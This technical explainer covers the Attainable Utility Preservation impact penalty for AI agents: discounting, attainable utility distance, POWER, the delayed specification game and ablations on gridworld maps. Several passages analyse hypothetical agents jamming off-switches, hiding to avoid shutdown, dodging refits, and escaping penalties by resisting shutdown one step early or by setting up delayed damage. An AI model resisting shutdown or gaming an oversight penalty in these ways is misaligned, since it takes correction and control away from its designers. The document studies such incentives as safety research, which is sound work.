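| 0.996 | 1 | 9.8 | 250 | 3.9% |

At γ = 0.9, walking ten steps away from an object could reduce the robot's power by well over half as much as destroying it would. At γ = 0.996, the default in the gridworld experiments of Turner and colleagues, walking away reduces power much less than destroying the object does. Consistent with this, low values of γ in their experiments led to large penalties for movement itself, because the auxiliary Q-values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. The best value on the map with the crate was about 0.996. Higher values did worse because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

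Only half of the argument applies to irreversible actions. The robot can break a whole vase in a single step, so breaking it can't raise the attainable utility of any goal by more than 1. The robot can't undo the break, so the loss has no comparable limit and can approach 250. More generally, at γ = 0.996 a single action can raise the expected attainable utility of any goal by at most 1 above its present level, but can lower it by almost 250. This extends the result for γ = 1 to agents that discount the future. A single step can produce a large gain only relative to a baseline in which the agent would have lost attainable utility, such as when someone is about to switch the robot off.

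Two states can be close in attainable utility even when the agent can't move between them. For instance, if two chutes drop the robot into the same room, their attainable utilities differ only by the difference in reward between the chutes themselves. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, that difference is at most 1.

### Effects that take more than one step

Stepwise inaction has its own weakness when effects are delayed. Turner and colleagues illustrated it with an off-switch and a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent remains on. The agent will shut down permanently unless it disables the switch within the first two steps.

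At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch on the first step makes this goal worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Turner and colleagues gave the value of the no-op as γ/(1 − γ) = 249, one step's reward less, so the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. If they had compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, the penalty would have been 250. (Even the 1 seems generous. The agent is on while it waits, so if it collects the reward for that step as well, the two values are equal and the penalty is 0.)

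The penalty is low because the no-op's Q-value assumes that the agent will disable the switch one step later, so the comparison leaves out shutdown. This is why the agent disabled the switch in the gridworld tests of one-step AUP.

On the second step, doing nothing leads directly to shutdown, so the penalty for disabling the switch is about 250. An agent that wants to stay on can avoid nearly all of this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier. This kind of penalty therefore discourages last-minute resistance to shutdown but not resistance that the agent plans in advance, which is probably more worrying.

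Delayed damage can escape the penalty in the same way. If the robot sets a vase rocking on a shelf and could still steady it on the next step, the robot has lost almost no attainable utility, so its penalty is close to zero. On the next step it does nothing, which has a penalty of exactly zero, and the vase falls and breaks.

Comparing longer stretches of time fixes this. The agent uses a model of its environment to simulate two futures, called rollouts. In the first, it takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and in the second, it does nothing throughout. The penalty is the difference in attainable utilities at the end of the two rollouts. In the off-switch example, the agent is still on at the end of the first rollout and has shut down by the end of the second, so the difference is about 250 even if the agent disables the switch early. In the rocking vase example, the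 vase is broken at the end of the first rollout and whole at the end of the second.

In the experiments, the agents that planned ahead used rollouts up to the ninth time step. The length didn't affect the results as long as the rollout included the relevant event, which was easy to ensure on maps where an episode lasted at most 20 steps. These rollouts would be too short for a switch with a twelve-step deadline, because the agent could still disable it after nine idle steps, and the penalty would again be close to zero. The agents also had perfect models of their environments. An agent without one may fail to predict the effect that the rollout is supposed to reveal.

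### The discount rate can reverse the ranking

The discount rate γ determined whether entering the corridor or jumping the gap sought more POWER. It can also determine whether an action counts as a gain or a loss, even with a fixed baseline and immediate effects. The thesis shows that if actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards are independent and identically distributed, the action that seeks the most POWER at γ = 0 is the one leading to the state with the most possible next states. At γ = 1, only long-run possibilities matter.

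These two criteria can conflict. A robot on a landing can stay there, step onto a balcony or enter a workshop. From the balcony it can choose among four ledges, but every ledge drops it into a pit one step later. From the workshop it can move to a storeroom, and it can stay in either room. It can't return to the landing. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER after each action is as follows.

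| Action | POWER afterwards, γ = 0 | POWER afterwards, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the landing | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Step onto the balcony | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Enter the workshop | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At γ = 0, the balcony is best because it has four next states, while the landing has three and the workshop has two. At γ = 1, the balcony is worst because all four ledges end in the same pit. Staying on the landing is then best, as Proposition F.219 requires, because the robot can still end up there or in the workshop, the storeroom or the pit. For γ between 0 and 1, the robot's POWER on the balcony is 0.8 − 0.3γ, which is lower than its POWER in the workshop when γ exceeds 4/9.

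If staying on the landing is the no-op, stepping onto the balcony raises the robot's power by 0.05 at γ = 0 and lowers it by 0.3 at γ = 1. A designer who sets γ for the auxiliary goals therefore also decides which of the robot's moves count as gaining power.

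## How the attainable utility penalty relates to a change in average power

In the factory example, the mean absolute difference in the AUP formula always equals the size of the change in the robot's average attainable utility. Rolling into the vase lowers the average for the two auxiliary goals from 0.905 to 0.5, a drop of 0.405, and the mean absolute difference is also 0.405. The two also match for going round the vase and for jamming the off-switch, because none of these actions makes one goal easier to achieve and the other harder.

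Suppose a worker is about to replace the robot's gripper with a paint sprayer, and the robot can either do nothing or dodge and keep the gripper permanently. One auxiliary goal is to shelve a vase, which needs the gripper, and the other is to paint a wall, which needs the sprayer. If the robot dodges, shelving is worth 0.81 and painting is worth 0. Doing nothing swaps these values. The average is 0.405 in both cases, but the mean absolute difference between them is 0.81, twice as large as for breaking the vase.

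So the penalty can be large even when average power hasn't changed. But Turner showed in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that average power can't change much when the penalty is small, provided that the auxiliary goals represent the goal distribution that defines average power and that one further condition on rewards holds.

### Attainable utility distance

Turner and colleagues interpreted the penalty geometrically. They treated the attainable utility of each auxiliary goal as a coordinate, so each situation is a point in a space with one dimension per goal. Keeping the gripper puts the robot at (0.81, 0), and accepting the sprayer puts it at (0, 0.81). The unscaled penalty in their paper is the L₁ distance between two such points, or the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. Average attainable utility is the mean of a point's coordinates, so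 two points can be far apart and still have the same mean.

The thesis replaces the list of goals with a goal distribution D. It also allows for actions with uncertain outcomes, so it compares two probability distributions over states, Δ and Δ′. Write V\*(Δ) for the expected attainable utility of a goal when the agent's state is drawn from Δ. The attainable utility distance is then

d(Δ, Δ′) = E[ |V\*(Δ) − V\*(Δ′)| ]

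where the outer average is over goals from D. For each goal separately, one averages over the possible states, takes the difference and drops its sign. Only then does one average over goals.

Because of this order, a gamble's possible gains and losses can cancel within each goal. Suppose an action is equally likely to double the robot's attainable utility for every goal or to reduce it to zero. Compared with a baseline in which nothing changes, the distance is 0. Expected average optimal value doesn't change either, so neither quantity reflects the risk.

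To connect the distance with the penalty, let Δₐ be the distribution of the next state after action a, and Δ₀ the distribution after the no-op. If rewards depend only on the state, the Q-values for a goal R are

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ V\*(Δₐ)

Q(s, no-op) = R(s) + γ V\*(Δ₀)

The current reward R(s) is the same in both lines and cancels when we subtract them, leaving

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| = γ |V\*(Δₐ) − V\*(Δ₀)|

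Averaging over D and multiplying by the weight λ gives λγ × d(Δₐ, Δ₀). The AUP penalty takes the same average over n auxiliary goals instead of the whole distribution. If the designer draws those goals independently from D, the penalty is therefore a sampling estimate of λγ times the attainable utility distance, and it is correct on average for any given action. (If rewards also depend on the action, the difference between the two immediate rewards remains. With rewards between 0 and 1, it changes the result for each goal by at most 1.)

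The gridworld experiments come close to this setup. By default, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary goals from the same independent uniform distribution that gave the pit a POWER of 1/2. They divided by the total of the no-op Q-values, so their penalty estimated the distance as a fraction of what the agent could have achieved after a no-op.

### The distance is at least the change in the average

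The attainable utility distance between two situations is at least the absolute difference in their average optimal value (Proposition F.228 in the thesis).

Fix Δ and Δ′, and for each goal let x = V\*(Δ) − V\*(Δ′). Then x is positive for goals the agent can achieve better from Δ, and negative for those it can achieve better from Δ′. The distance is the average of |x| over goals, E[|x|]. The difference in average optimal value is E[x], since averaging over goals and states gives the same result in either order.

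Every number lies between minus its absolute value and its absolute value:

−|x| ≤ x ≤ |x|

Averaging over goals preserves both inequalities:

−E[|x|] ≤ E[x] ≤ E[|x|]

So E[x] is at most E[|x|] in size, whatever its sign, which is the claim:

d(Δ, Δ′) ≥ |E[V\*(Δ)] − E[V\*(Δ′)]|

Let G be the average gain in attainable utility, counting 0 for goals that lose, and L the average loss, counting 0 for goals that gain. The distance is G + L and the change in the average is G − L, so the distance exceeds the size of the change by twice the smaller of G and L. The two are equal only if almost no goals lose or almost no goals gain. For the robot that dodges the worker, G and L are both 0.405, so the distance is 0.81 and the change is 0.

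Finishing a task in the gridworlds was an extreme case of attainable utilities all changing in the same direction. The episode ended when the agent reached the goal square, so every auxiliary Q-value fell to zero. The sum of the absolute differences therefore equaled the no-op total, and dividing by that total left a penalty of exactly λ. Since the reward for reaching the square was 1, the agent's net reward was 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 it never finished.

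### From average optimal value to POWER

Rearranging the definition of POWER gives

E[V\*(s)] = (γ/(1 − γ)) × POWER(s) + E[R(s)]

Average optimal value can therefore change because POWER changes or because the mean reward of the agent's state changes. The mean reward drops out of the comparison if it is the same in both situations, as it is whenever rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. In that case

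d(Δₐ, Δ₀) ≥ (γ/(1 − γ)) × |change in expected POWER|

Since the penalty estimates λγ times the distance, the change in expected POWER is at most (1 − γ)/(λγ²) times the penalty, apart from sampling error. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an action with a penalty of 1 changes expected POWER by at most about 0.12. With γ = 0.996, the limit is about 0.004. A penalty of 1 is small at that discount rate because the attainable utility of a single goal can be as high as 250.

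The condition on mean rewards matters most for impatient agents. Suppose that, for every goal in D, one room gives a reward of 0.5 on arrival and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing on arrival and 1 on the next step. At γ = 0.5, both rooms are worth 0.5 for every goal, so the distance between them is 0, and so is the penalty. But POWER leaves out the current reward, so it is 0 in the first room and 0.5 in the second.

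A difference in average optimal value can also produce a penalty when POWER stays the same. At γ = 0.5, the trapdoor that gave a reward of 5 has an average optimal value of 5.5, and the pit below it has an average of 1. Both have a POWER of 0.5, but the distance between them is at least 4.5.

This complication disappears as γ approaches 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, mean rewards can differ by at most 1, which is equivalent to a difference in POWER of at most (1 − γ)/γ. This bound is 1 at γ = 0.5, which makes the guarantee useless, but about 0.004 at γ = 0.996.

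Naiff and Goel say that AUP has a bonus: an agent that preserves its attainable utilities has an incentive not to amass power. Proposition F.228 supports this, but only when the agent's power is compared with what it would have after one idle step, as it is in the penalty. An agent that disables its off-switch one step early still avoids nearly all of the penalty, because its power would have been almost the same if it had idled for that step.

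An agent might also try to gain power through many small steps. If nothing changes while the agent is idle, this doesn't let it avoid the penalty, because attainable utility distance obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from the first situation to the last is at most the sum of the distances in between. The penalties therefore add up to at least λγ times the total change in average optimal value. But the agent discounts later penalties, so it can still reduce the discounted total somewhat by proceeding slowly.

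### A swap and a loss

The gap between penalty and power is easiest to see with independent uniform rewards and γ near 1. Multiplying attainable utilities by 1 − γ puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same factor normalizes the attainable utility distance. On this scale, a robot that ends up in one room for good has an attainable utility nearly equal to that room's reward, since a few steps spent elsewhere barely count.

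Suppose the robot is on a conveyor that will drop it into pit A, but it can lean over to land in pit B instead. It can't leave either pit. Each pit has a POWER of 1/2, so leaning over doesn't change the robot's power. But for any particular goal, the two pits have different rewards. The difference between them is the larger of two uniform draws minus the smaller, which averages 2/3 − 1/3, so the normalized distance is 1/3.

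Now suppose the robot is at a junction from which it can settle in room A or room B, and it does something that bolts the door to B. Its POWER falls from 2/3, the same as the workshop's, to 1/2, the same as a pit's. Attainable utility doesn't change for the half of all goals for which A is the better room, and it falls for the rest. Because it doesn't rise for any goal, the distance equals the fall in the average, 1/6.

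Moving the robot from one pit to another thus has twice the penalty of taking away one of its two rooms, even though only losing the room reduces its power. The move amounts to gaining B and then losing A, and each of these changes has a distance of 1/6. Their effects on average power cancel, but their contributions to the penalty add up, because goals that prefer B gain and goals that prefer A lose.

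Other cases follow from the same calculation. For any two numbers, the absolute difference is twice the larger minus their sum. The normalized distance between two sets of rooms is therefore twice the average best reward in the combined set, minus the sum of the average best rewards in the two separate sets. The best reward among n rooms averages n/(n + 1).

| Where the robot can settle after doing nothing | Where it can settle after the action | Change in POWER | Normalized distance |
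|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 0.33 |
| A or B | A | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| A | A or B | +0.17 | 0.17 |
| A or B | A or C | 0 | 0.17 |
| A | B or C | +0.17 | 0.33 |
| Nine rooms | One of the nine | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nine rooms | Nine different rooms | 0 | 0.09 |

The factor of two depends on where the robot starts. A robot that can choose between two rooms incurs the same penalty for losing one of them as for exchanging it for a third. For a robot with nine rooms, the penalty for replacing all of them is less than a quarter of the penalty for losing eight. Most goals have a good option among any nine rooms, so it matters little which nine the robot has.

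The fifth row describes jamming an off-switch, if A stands for being switched off and B and C for the workshop and the storeroom. The distance is twice the gain in POWER, because some goals assign a high reward to being off, and the attainable utility for those goals falls when the robot stays on. The distance is the same as for moving from pit A to pit B, which leaves power unchanged, so a designer couldn't tell from the size of the penalty alone which of the two had happened.

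### How much a few sampled goals can detect

These figures are averages over all goals in D, but an agent's penalty uses only a sample. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same number as for estimating POWER: with about 740 goals, the normalized distance for one comparison is within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability. An agent makes many comparisons, and the bound requires about 3,500 goals for a million of them to all be that accurate with the same probability. For a single comparison, again with 95% probability, the bound limits the error to 0.25 with 30 goals and to 0.61 with five, which is too loose to be useful.

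Errors are usually smaller than the guarantee allows. For both the swap and the loss, the standard deviation across goals is about 0.24, so the typical error is 0.04 with 30 goals and 0.11 with five. With five goals, an estimate of the loss would still often be off by more than half its true value of 0.17.

With a single auxiliary goal, the penalty for bolting the door to room B would be zero half the time, because the goal might prefer room A. In SafeLife, one randomly generated goal was enough for the agent to avoid side effects, but a single goal can miss a change entirely, so this result is better evidence that attainable utilities in that environment change together than that one goal can estimate a distance. Sampling errors also don't cancel over time, because the agent keeps the same auxiliary goals throughout. If none of them favors room B, the agent can bolt that door every time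 without a penalty.

There is no sampling error if D is defined as the distribution that puts equal weight on each auxiliary goal. The penalty is then exactly λγ times the distance, and Proposition F.228 holds exactly, but its guarantee covers only the average over those goals.

Either reading assumes that the agent knows the optimal Q-values. In practice, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* acknowledges, the agent uses learned Q-values instead. If each learned value is within e of the true one, the mean absolute difference is off by at most 2e. Small errors are harmless, but at γ = 0.996 an error of 1% of the largest possible value is 2.5, which could make the penalty for an ordinary step as large as the penalty for an irreversible action.

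### When the penalty for swaps matters

The robot can swap one set of abilities for another only if it would lose something by doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves it where it is, the limit on gains from a single action applies, so its attainable utility for any goal can rise by at most 1, or 1 − γ on the normalized scale. The average gain G is then at most 1 − γ, and the normalized distance exceeds the absolute change in normalized average optimal value by at most 2(1 − γ), which is 0.008 at γ = 0.996.

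If nothing changes until the agent acts, the penalty is therefore very nearly a penalty for losing average power. A robot at the junction that walks into room A and locks itself in loses B, but it hasn't swapped B for A, because it could already have had A. Swaps occur when events are already under way, such as when a conveyor is running or a worker is approaching with a paint sprayer.

Those are often situations in which people are trying to change what the robot does. A designer who cared only about average power could average over goals before taking the absolute value. Dodging the worker would then have no penalty, since the gripper and the sprayer are equally useful on average. Under AUP, dodging has a penalty of 0.81λ. Turner and colleagues argued for penalizing gains because designers must stay able to correct the agent. The same reason extends to dodging, because refitting the robot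 for a different job is also a correction, even though it leaves the robot just as powerful.

Penalizing swaps also protects individual goals, which matters because a high average doesn't help the designers if their correct goal has lost attainable utility. A small distance limits how many goals can lose much. If the normalized distance is 0.01, attainable utility can have changed by more than 0.1 for at most 10% of goals in D, because otherwise the average change would be above 0.01. A small change in POWER sets no such limit, since half of all goals could become impossible while gains for the other half offset the loss.

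Relative reachability is an earlier impact measure that tracks how easily the agent can reach each state. Like AUP, it does not let a gain for one goal cancel a loss for another. Naiff and Goel place both in a family of measures that compute a difference in value for each goal, apply a function to it and take a weighted sum. AUP uses the absolute value as that function, while relative reachability counts only decreases.

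The drawback is that some harmless work has a large penalty. Suppose a belt carries a parcel to bin A, and a robot's task is to divert it to bin B. Nobody can retrieve the parcel from either bin. If nothing else in this world can change, diverting the parcel is the same as moving from pit A to pit B. At γ = 0.9, the distance before normalization is (1/3)/(1 − 0.9), or 3.33, so the penalty is 3λ. With a reward of 1 for the correct bin, the robot does its job only if λ is below 1/3.

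Lowering λ also lowers the penalty for jamming an off-switch. When γ is near 1, jamming the switch has the same distance as diverting the parcel, so if both led to the same reward, no value of λ would prevent the robot from jamming the switch while still allowing it to divert the parcel. A penalty on the change in POWER would apply only to jamming, because diverting the parcel doesn't change POWER.

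The problem is smaller in a larger world. If the robot can do many other things afterwards, the parcel makes little difference to most randomly drawn goals, just as replacing nine rooms with nine others did. But the penalty then also does little to protect the few goals that depend on where the parcel goes, and the goal the designers meant to specify could be one of them.

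## Whether to penalize gains, losses or both

AUP ignores the sign of each change in attainable utility, so it penalizes an agent as much for gaining an ability as for losing one. Turner and colleagues admitted that this seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. A designer could instead keep the sign, or penalize only gains or only losses.

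*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice between penalizing only losses and penalizing every change as a separate design decision. In the family of measures that includes AUP, a designer can combine either option with any baseline and any set of goals.

Relative reachability penalizes only decreases in reachability. In one gridworld, an agent must push a box out of its way, either right or down, and can't fully undo either push. If it pushes the box right, it can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box. If it pushes the box down, the box is stuck in a corner. A measure that only checks whether the agent can restore the earlier state gives both pushes the maximum penalty. Relative reachability averages the losses over all states, so it penalizes the push into the corner more. The penalty can be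 outweighed, so an agent tasked with making an omelette can still break eggs if the omelette is worth enough.

The table below applies five rules to four things the factory robot might do at γ = 0.9. In the column for keeping the gripper, the robot dodges a worker with a paint sprayer, and its auxiliary goals are shelving and painting. In the other columns, the auxiliary goals are shelving and running. Each entry is the penalty at λ = 1, and a negative penalty is a bonus.

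| Rule | Break the vase | Jam the off-switch | Keep the gripper | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for losses | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.855 |
| Charge for gains | 0 | 0.855 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Charge for both (AUP) | 0.405 | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| Charge for losses, pay for gains | 0.405 | −0.855 | 0 | 0.855 |
| Charge for gains, pay for losses | −0.405 | 0.855 | 0 | −0.855 |

The first rule doesn't penalize jamming the switch, three others penalize it heavily, and the fourth rewards it. An agent that will learn its real goal later should stay ready to pursue that goal, which is an argument for rewarding the jamming. But people need to be able to stop the agent, which is an argument for penalizing it.

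### An agent that learns its goal later

A cook in an empty restaurant doesn't know what the next customer will order, so the cook prepares for a range of dishes. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this example to motivate a "delayed specification game". Chapter 3 of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* presents the same game.

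The game has two players, a human who knows the true reward function and an assistant who knows only the goal distribution D it is drawn from. Both always see the state of the world. At some random step t, the human announces the whole reward function. Before then, the assistant learns nothing about it. The announcement doesn't change the state of the world, and nothing the assistant does affects when the human makes it.

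This game formalizes the situation that motivated AUP, in which designers give an agent a flawed reward function and correct it later. The mean reward R̄(s), the reward for state s averaged over D, takes the place of the flawed function. Once the assistant knows the true goal, it should follow an optimal policy for it, so the remaining question is how it should act before the announcement.

Suppose the announcement comes at step t. Until then, the assistant's actions can't depend on which goal is the true one, so in each state sᵢ it earns R̄(sᵢ) on average. From step t on, it earns the attainable utility of the true goal, which averages E[V\*(sₜ)]. Its expected total is therefore

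Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ E[V\*(sₜ)]

with the sum running over the steps before t. We can replace the average optimal value with (γ/(1 − γ)) × POWER(sₜ) + R̄(sₜ), which is the definition of POWER rearranged. Multiplying everything by 1 − γ and averaging over possible announcement times then gives Theorem 3.7 of the thesis:

expected value = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)]

where the sum now includes step t. The first term is the average reward up to the correction, and the second is the discounted POWER that the assistant has when the correction arrives.

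POWER has a positive sign here, so an assistant that doesn't yet know its goal should seek more of it, and in some cases should seek only that. If the mean reward is the same in every state, as it is when rewards are independent and identically distributed, the first term is the same whatever the assistant does, so the best plan maximizes expected discounted POWER at the time of the correction. The same holds at γ = 1, where rewards from any finite period before the correction don't count.

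At the other extreme, if every state has the same POWER, only the mean reward matters. Mean reward also dominates when the correction is expected very far in the future, because the assistant would then spend almost all of its time without knowing the goal.

### When waiting is worth it

The theorem becomes easier to use if the human has the same chance p of announcing the goal at every step. The expected time of the announcement is then 1/p, so designers who expect to correct an assistant after about ten steps would set p = 0.1. Turner and colleagues chose this distribution because, among all distributions with a given mean, it assumes the least about when the correction will come, and because it is memoryless. An assistant that has waited five steps has the same expected wait ahead as one that has just started, so its best action depends only on its current state. Without this simplification,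 planning under uncertainty about the goal can be computationally intractable.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the assistant is in a waiting state worth 0 per step. It can stay there or enter one of two end states, which it can never leave. One end state is worth 1 per step and the other is worth 0, and the assistant thinks each is equally likely to be the one worth 1.

If it commits to an end state now, it earns an average of 0.5 at every step from the next one on. That is worth 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. If it waits for the announcement, it can then enter the right end state, which is worth 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9 at that moment. The announcement can come at step 1 at the earliest, and the average discount on it is 0.9p/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)). Waiting is therefore worth

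8.1p/(0.1 + 0.9p)

This exceeds 4.5 exactly when p is greater than 1/9. An assistant that expects to hear within nine steps on average should wait, and one that expects a longer delay should guess. The assistant should never wait for a while and then guess, because its position doesn't change while it hears nothing.

Proposition 3.12 in the thesis rewrites the game in a form that resembles an impact penalty. Let sᵢ⁰ be the state the assistant would be in at step i if it had followed a fixed no-op policy from the start. A plan is optimal before the announcement if it maximizes the reward

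R̄(sᵢ) − (p/(1 − p)) × (E[V\*(sᵢ⁰)] − E[V\*(sᵢ)])

at a discount rate of (1 − p)γ. The assistant earns the mean reward and pays for any loss of average optimal value compared with never having acted. The weight on that loss, p/(1 − p), is the odds that the human announces the goal at a given step. The discount rate is lower than γ because the plan is needed only while the assistant is still uninformed, and the probability of that shrinks by a factor of 1 − p at every step. The attainable utilities inside the formula still use γ.

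In the example, the average optimal value is 9 in the waiting state and 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in an end state. If the no-op is to stay put, the adjusted reward per step is 0 for waiting and 0.5 − 4p/(1 − p) in an end state. The end state's adjusted reward is negative when p/(1 − p) exceeds 1/8, which again means that p exceeds 1/9.

| Chance of an announcement per step | Weight on lost value | Adjusted reward per step in an end state | Value of waiting | Value of committing |
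|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.29 | 2.79 | 4.5 |
| 1/9 | 0.125 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 5.79 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −3.5 | 7.36 | 4.5 |

The weight approaches 0 as p does. The thesis wrongly claims that it grows without limit, and infers that AUP becomes more conservative when designers expect to make their correction later. By the thesis's own formula, an agent that expects a late correction should care less about keeping its options. The remark does not appear in the main text of the stand-alone paper by Turner and colleagues.

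The thesis also identifies the weight p/(1 − p) with AUP's λ. The paper that introduced AUP had described λ only loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly misspecified the reward might be. The two weights play similar roles but aren't interchangeable. Proposition 3.12 penalizes a loss at every step that the assistant spends in the poorer state, while AUP penalizes it once, when the agent acts. In the example, committing raises the attainable utility of one goal by 0.9 and lowers that of the other by 8.1, so its AUP penalty is 4.5λ. At a discount rate of 0.9, an AUP agent with R̄ as its task reward therefore waits only if λ is above 1. With λ = p/(1 − p), it would commit for every p below 1/2, although waiting is better for every p above 1/9.

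### Paying for gains

The formula in Proposition 3.12 penalizes losses and also rewards gains. When the assistant has more average optimal value than it would have had after doing nothing, the bracketed term is negative and the assistant receives the difference as a reward.

Choosing a different no-op can't remove the bonus. The value of the no-op state depends on how many steps have passed, not on what the assistant has done, so subtracting it shifts every plan's total by the same amount. Suppose that, in the example, the no-op policy is to walk straight into one of the end states. From step 1 on, committing has an adjusted reward of 0.5 per step with no penalty, and waiting has a bonus of 4p/(1 − p). This replaces the first no-op's penalty for losing options with a bonus for keeping them, but waiting is still better exactly when p exceeds 1/9.

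Penalizing only losses therefore departs from the game. The assistant would still avoid giving up options, but it would have no incentive to acquire new ones, even when doing so would help it achieve whatever goal the human announces. Penalizing each goal's loss separately departs further. For example, a robot might be asked to shelve or to paint, with equal probability, and a gripper might be as useful for shelving as a sprayer is for painting. In the game, the robot has no reason to prefer either tool, but a separate penalty for each goal's loss discourages it from swapping one for the other.

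Rewarding gains in POWER becomes a problem when people want to stop the agent. Suppose the game's environment includes the worker at the off-switch. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, the robot again has a POWER of 1/2 if it is off and 2/3 if it has jammed the switch. Mean rewards are the same everywhere, so the best plan is the one that gives the robot more POWER, which is to jam the switch. This makes sense within the game, because a robot that is off when the announcement arrives can't act on it.

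Turner and colleagues warned directly after their theorem that an agent may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it, in order to best pursue its present objective. An agent that wanders too far away may also become hard to reach and correct.

The game leaves out the first danger by assuming that the assistant can't affect when the announcement comes. The assistant also has no motive to delay the announcement, because its success depends on the true goal and learning that goal can only help. In the table above, the value of waiting rises with p. By contrast, an agent built to maximize a flawed reward function does better by that reward if it is never corrected, because a correction would redirect it away from maximizing it.

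### Keeping people able to stop the agent

Turner and colleagues based their case for penalizing gains on this second kind of agent. If an agent predicts that it will be shut down unless it acts, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't earn its task reward while it is off. It might hide in the factory, for example. Hiding raises the attainable utility of nearly every auxiliary goal compared with being off, so it incurs no penalty if only losses are penalized.

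The same point follows from the average gain G and average loss L across goals. AUP penalizes G + L, while a losses-only rule penalizes only L. The fall in average attainable utility is L − G, which is at most L, so a small penalty under the losses-only rule still rules out a large fall. It doesn't rule out a large rise, because G can be any size when L is zero. The thesis uses Proposition F.228 to explain why AUP agents accept shutdown, and that explanation works only if the penalty uses the absolute values of the changes.

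In *Conservative Agency* (2020), Turner and colleagues tested the choice of sign in five gridworlds using an ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Options (the crate), Damage (the person) and Correction (the off-switch) tested whether the penalty prevented harm. Offset (the rescued vase) and Interference (the pallet) tested whether the penalty caused harm.

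The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. Its score was this reward, minus 2 if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw the deduction. Each trial used the usual 30 random auxiliary goals, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agents learned the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, and most then planned nine steps ahead. The exceptions were an ordinary agent with no penalty and a model-free version of AUP that compared only single actions.

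| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, baseline of never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
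| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agents in the first two rows differed only in whether they were penalized for gains, and their results differed only on the off-switch map. Relative reachability also failed on that map, but it is a less clean comparison because it used a different baseline, different auxiliary goals and λ = 0.2. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used absolute values and their stepwise baseline, but did not run that version.

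Absolute values weren't enough by themselves, since the model-free agent, which missed delayed effects, paid for gains and still disabled the switch.

The agent could reach its goal only by disabling the off-switch, so passing the test meant letting the episode end with the task undone. The designers wanted this behavior, but the result comes from a single small map on which shutdown was always two steps away. The ablation supports the argument that penalizing only losses leaves resistance to shutdown unpenalized. It can't show how large λ has to be when the task is worth more or the agent has more time to prepare.

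### Scoring AUP by the delayed game

Turner and colleagues later returned to two of the maps, Options and Damage, to test whether AUP does well in the delayed specification game. They let an agent act for ten steps, revealed the true goal, and calculated how much reward an optimal policy could earn from there. Each agent's score was that amount, discounted, plus the true-goal reward it had earned in the first ten steps. They compared AUP with an ordinary agent that maximized the task reward.

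They first drew 1,000 true goals at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. On Options, the map with the crate, AUP scored higher for 780 of them, by 15.59 on average. On Damage, the map with the person, it scored higher for only 493, with an average advantage of 1.22 and a median of −0.03. Avoiding the person therefore made almost no difference for a typical random goal. Turner and colleagues did not know why the results on the two maps differed so much.

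They then used a true goal that matched what the designers would want, giving 1 per step for being at the task's goal square and −2 per step for having caused the side effect. AUP's advantage rose to 472 on Options and 495 on Damage. These numbers are large because the −2 recurs at every step, which adds up to −500 at γ = 0.996. When they reversed this goal, so that it rewarded the side effect, AUP scored only 2 points below the ordinary agent on Options and 20 below on Damage. It had lost a few steps' worth of reward but could still cause the side effect once it learned that it should.

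These results fit the first argument well. An agent that avoids irreversible changes early can serve either the intended goal or its opposite later, whereas the ordinary agent had made one of them impossible. But the results don't support penalizing gains, because neither map includes an event that would reduce the agent's abilities if it did nothing.

### A penalty that keeps its sign

The same researchers tried a version of AUP without absolute values. It subtracts the following from the task reward:

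λ × (1/n) × Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op))

They called this a power penalty because the average of the differences is the change in average optimal value, which is closely related to POWER. With λ = 0.01 and 20 auxiliary goals, the penalty led to the same behavior as AUP on both maps, and so to the same scores.

The sign matters because the formula penalizes gains and rewards losses at the same rate. In the factory example, breaking the vase lowers average attainable utility by 0.405, so the robot would get a bonus of 0.405λ in addition to the benefit of faster delivery. Raising λ would only strengthen the incentive to break the vase. The robot would get a bonus of 0.855λ for switching itself off.

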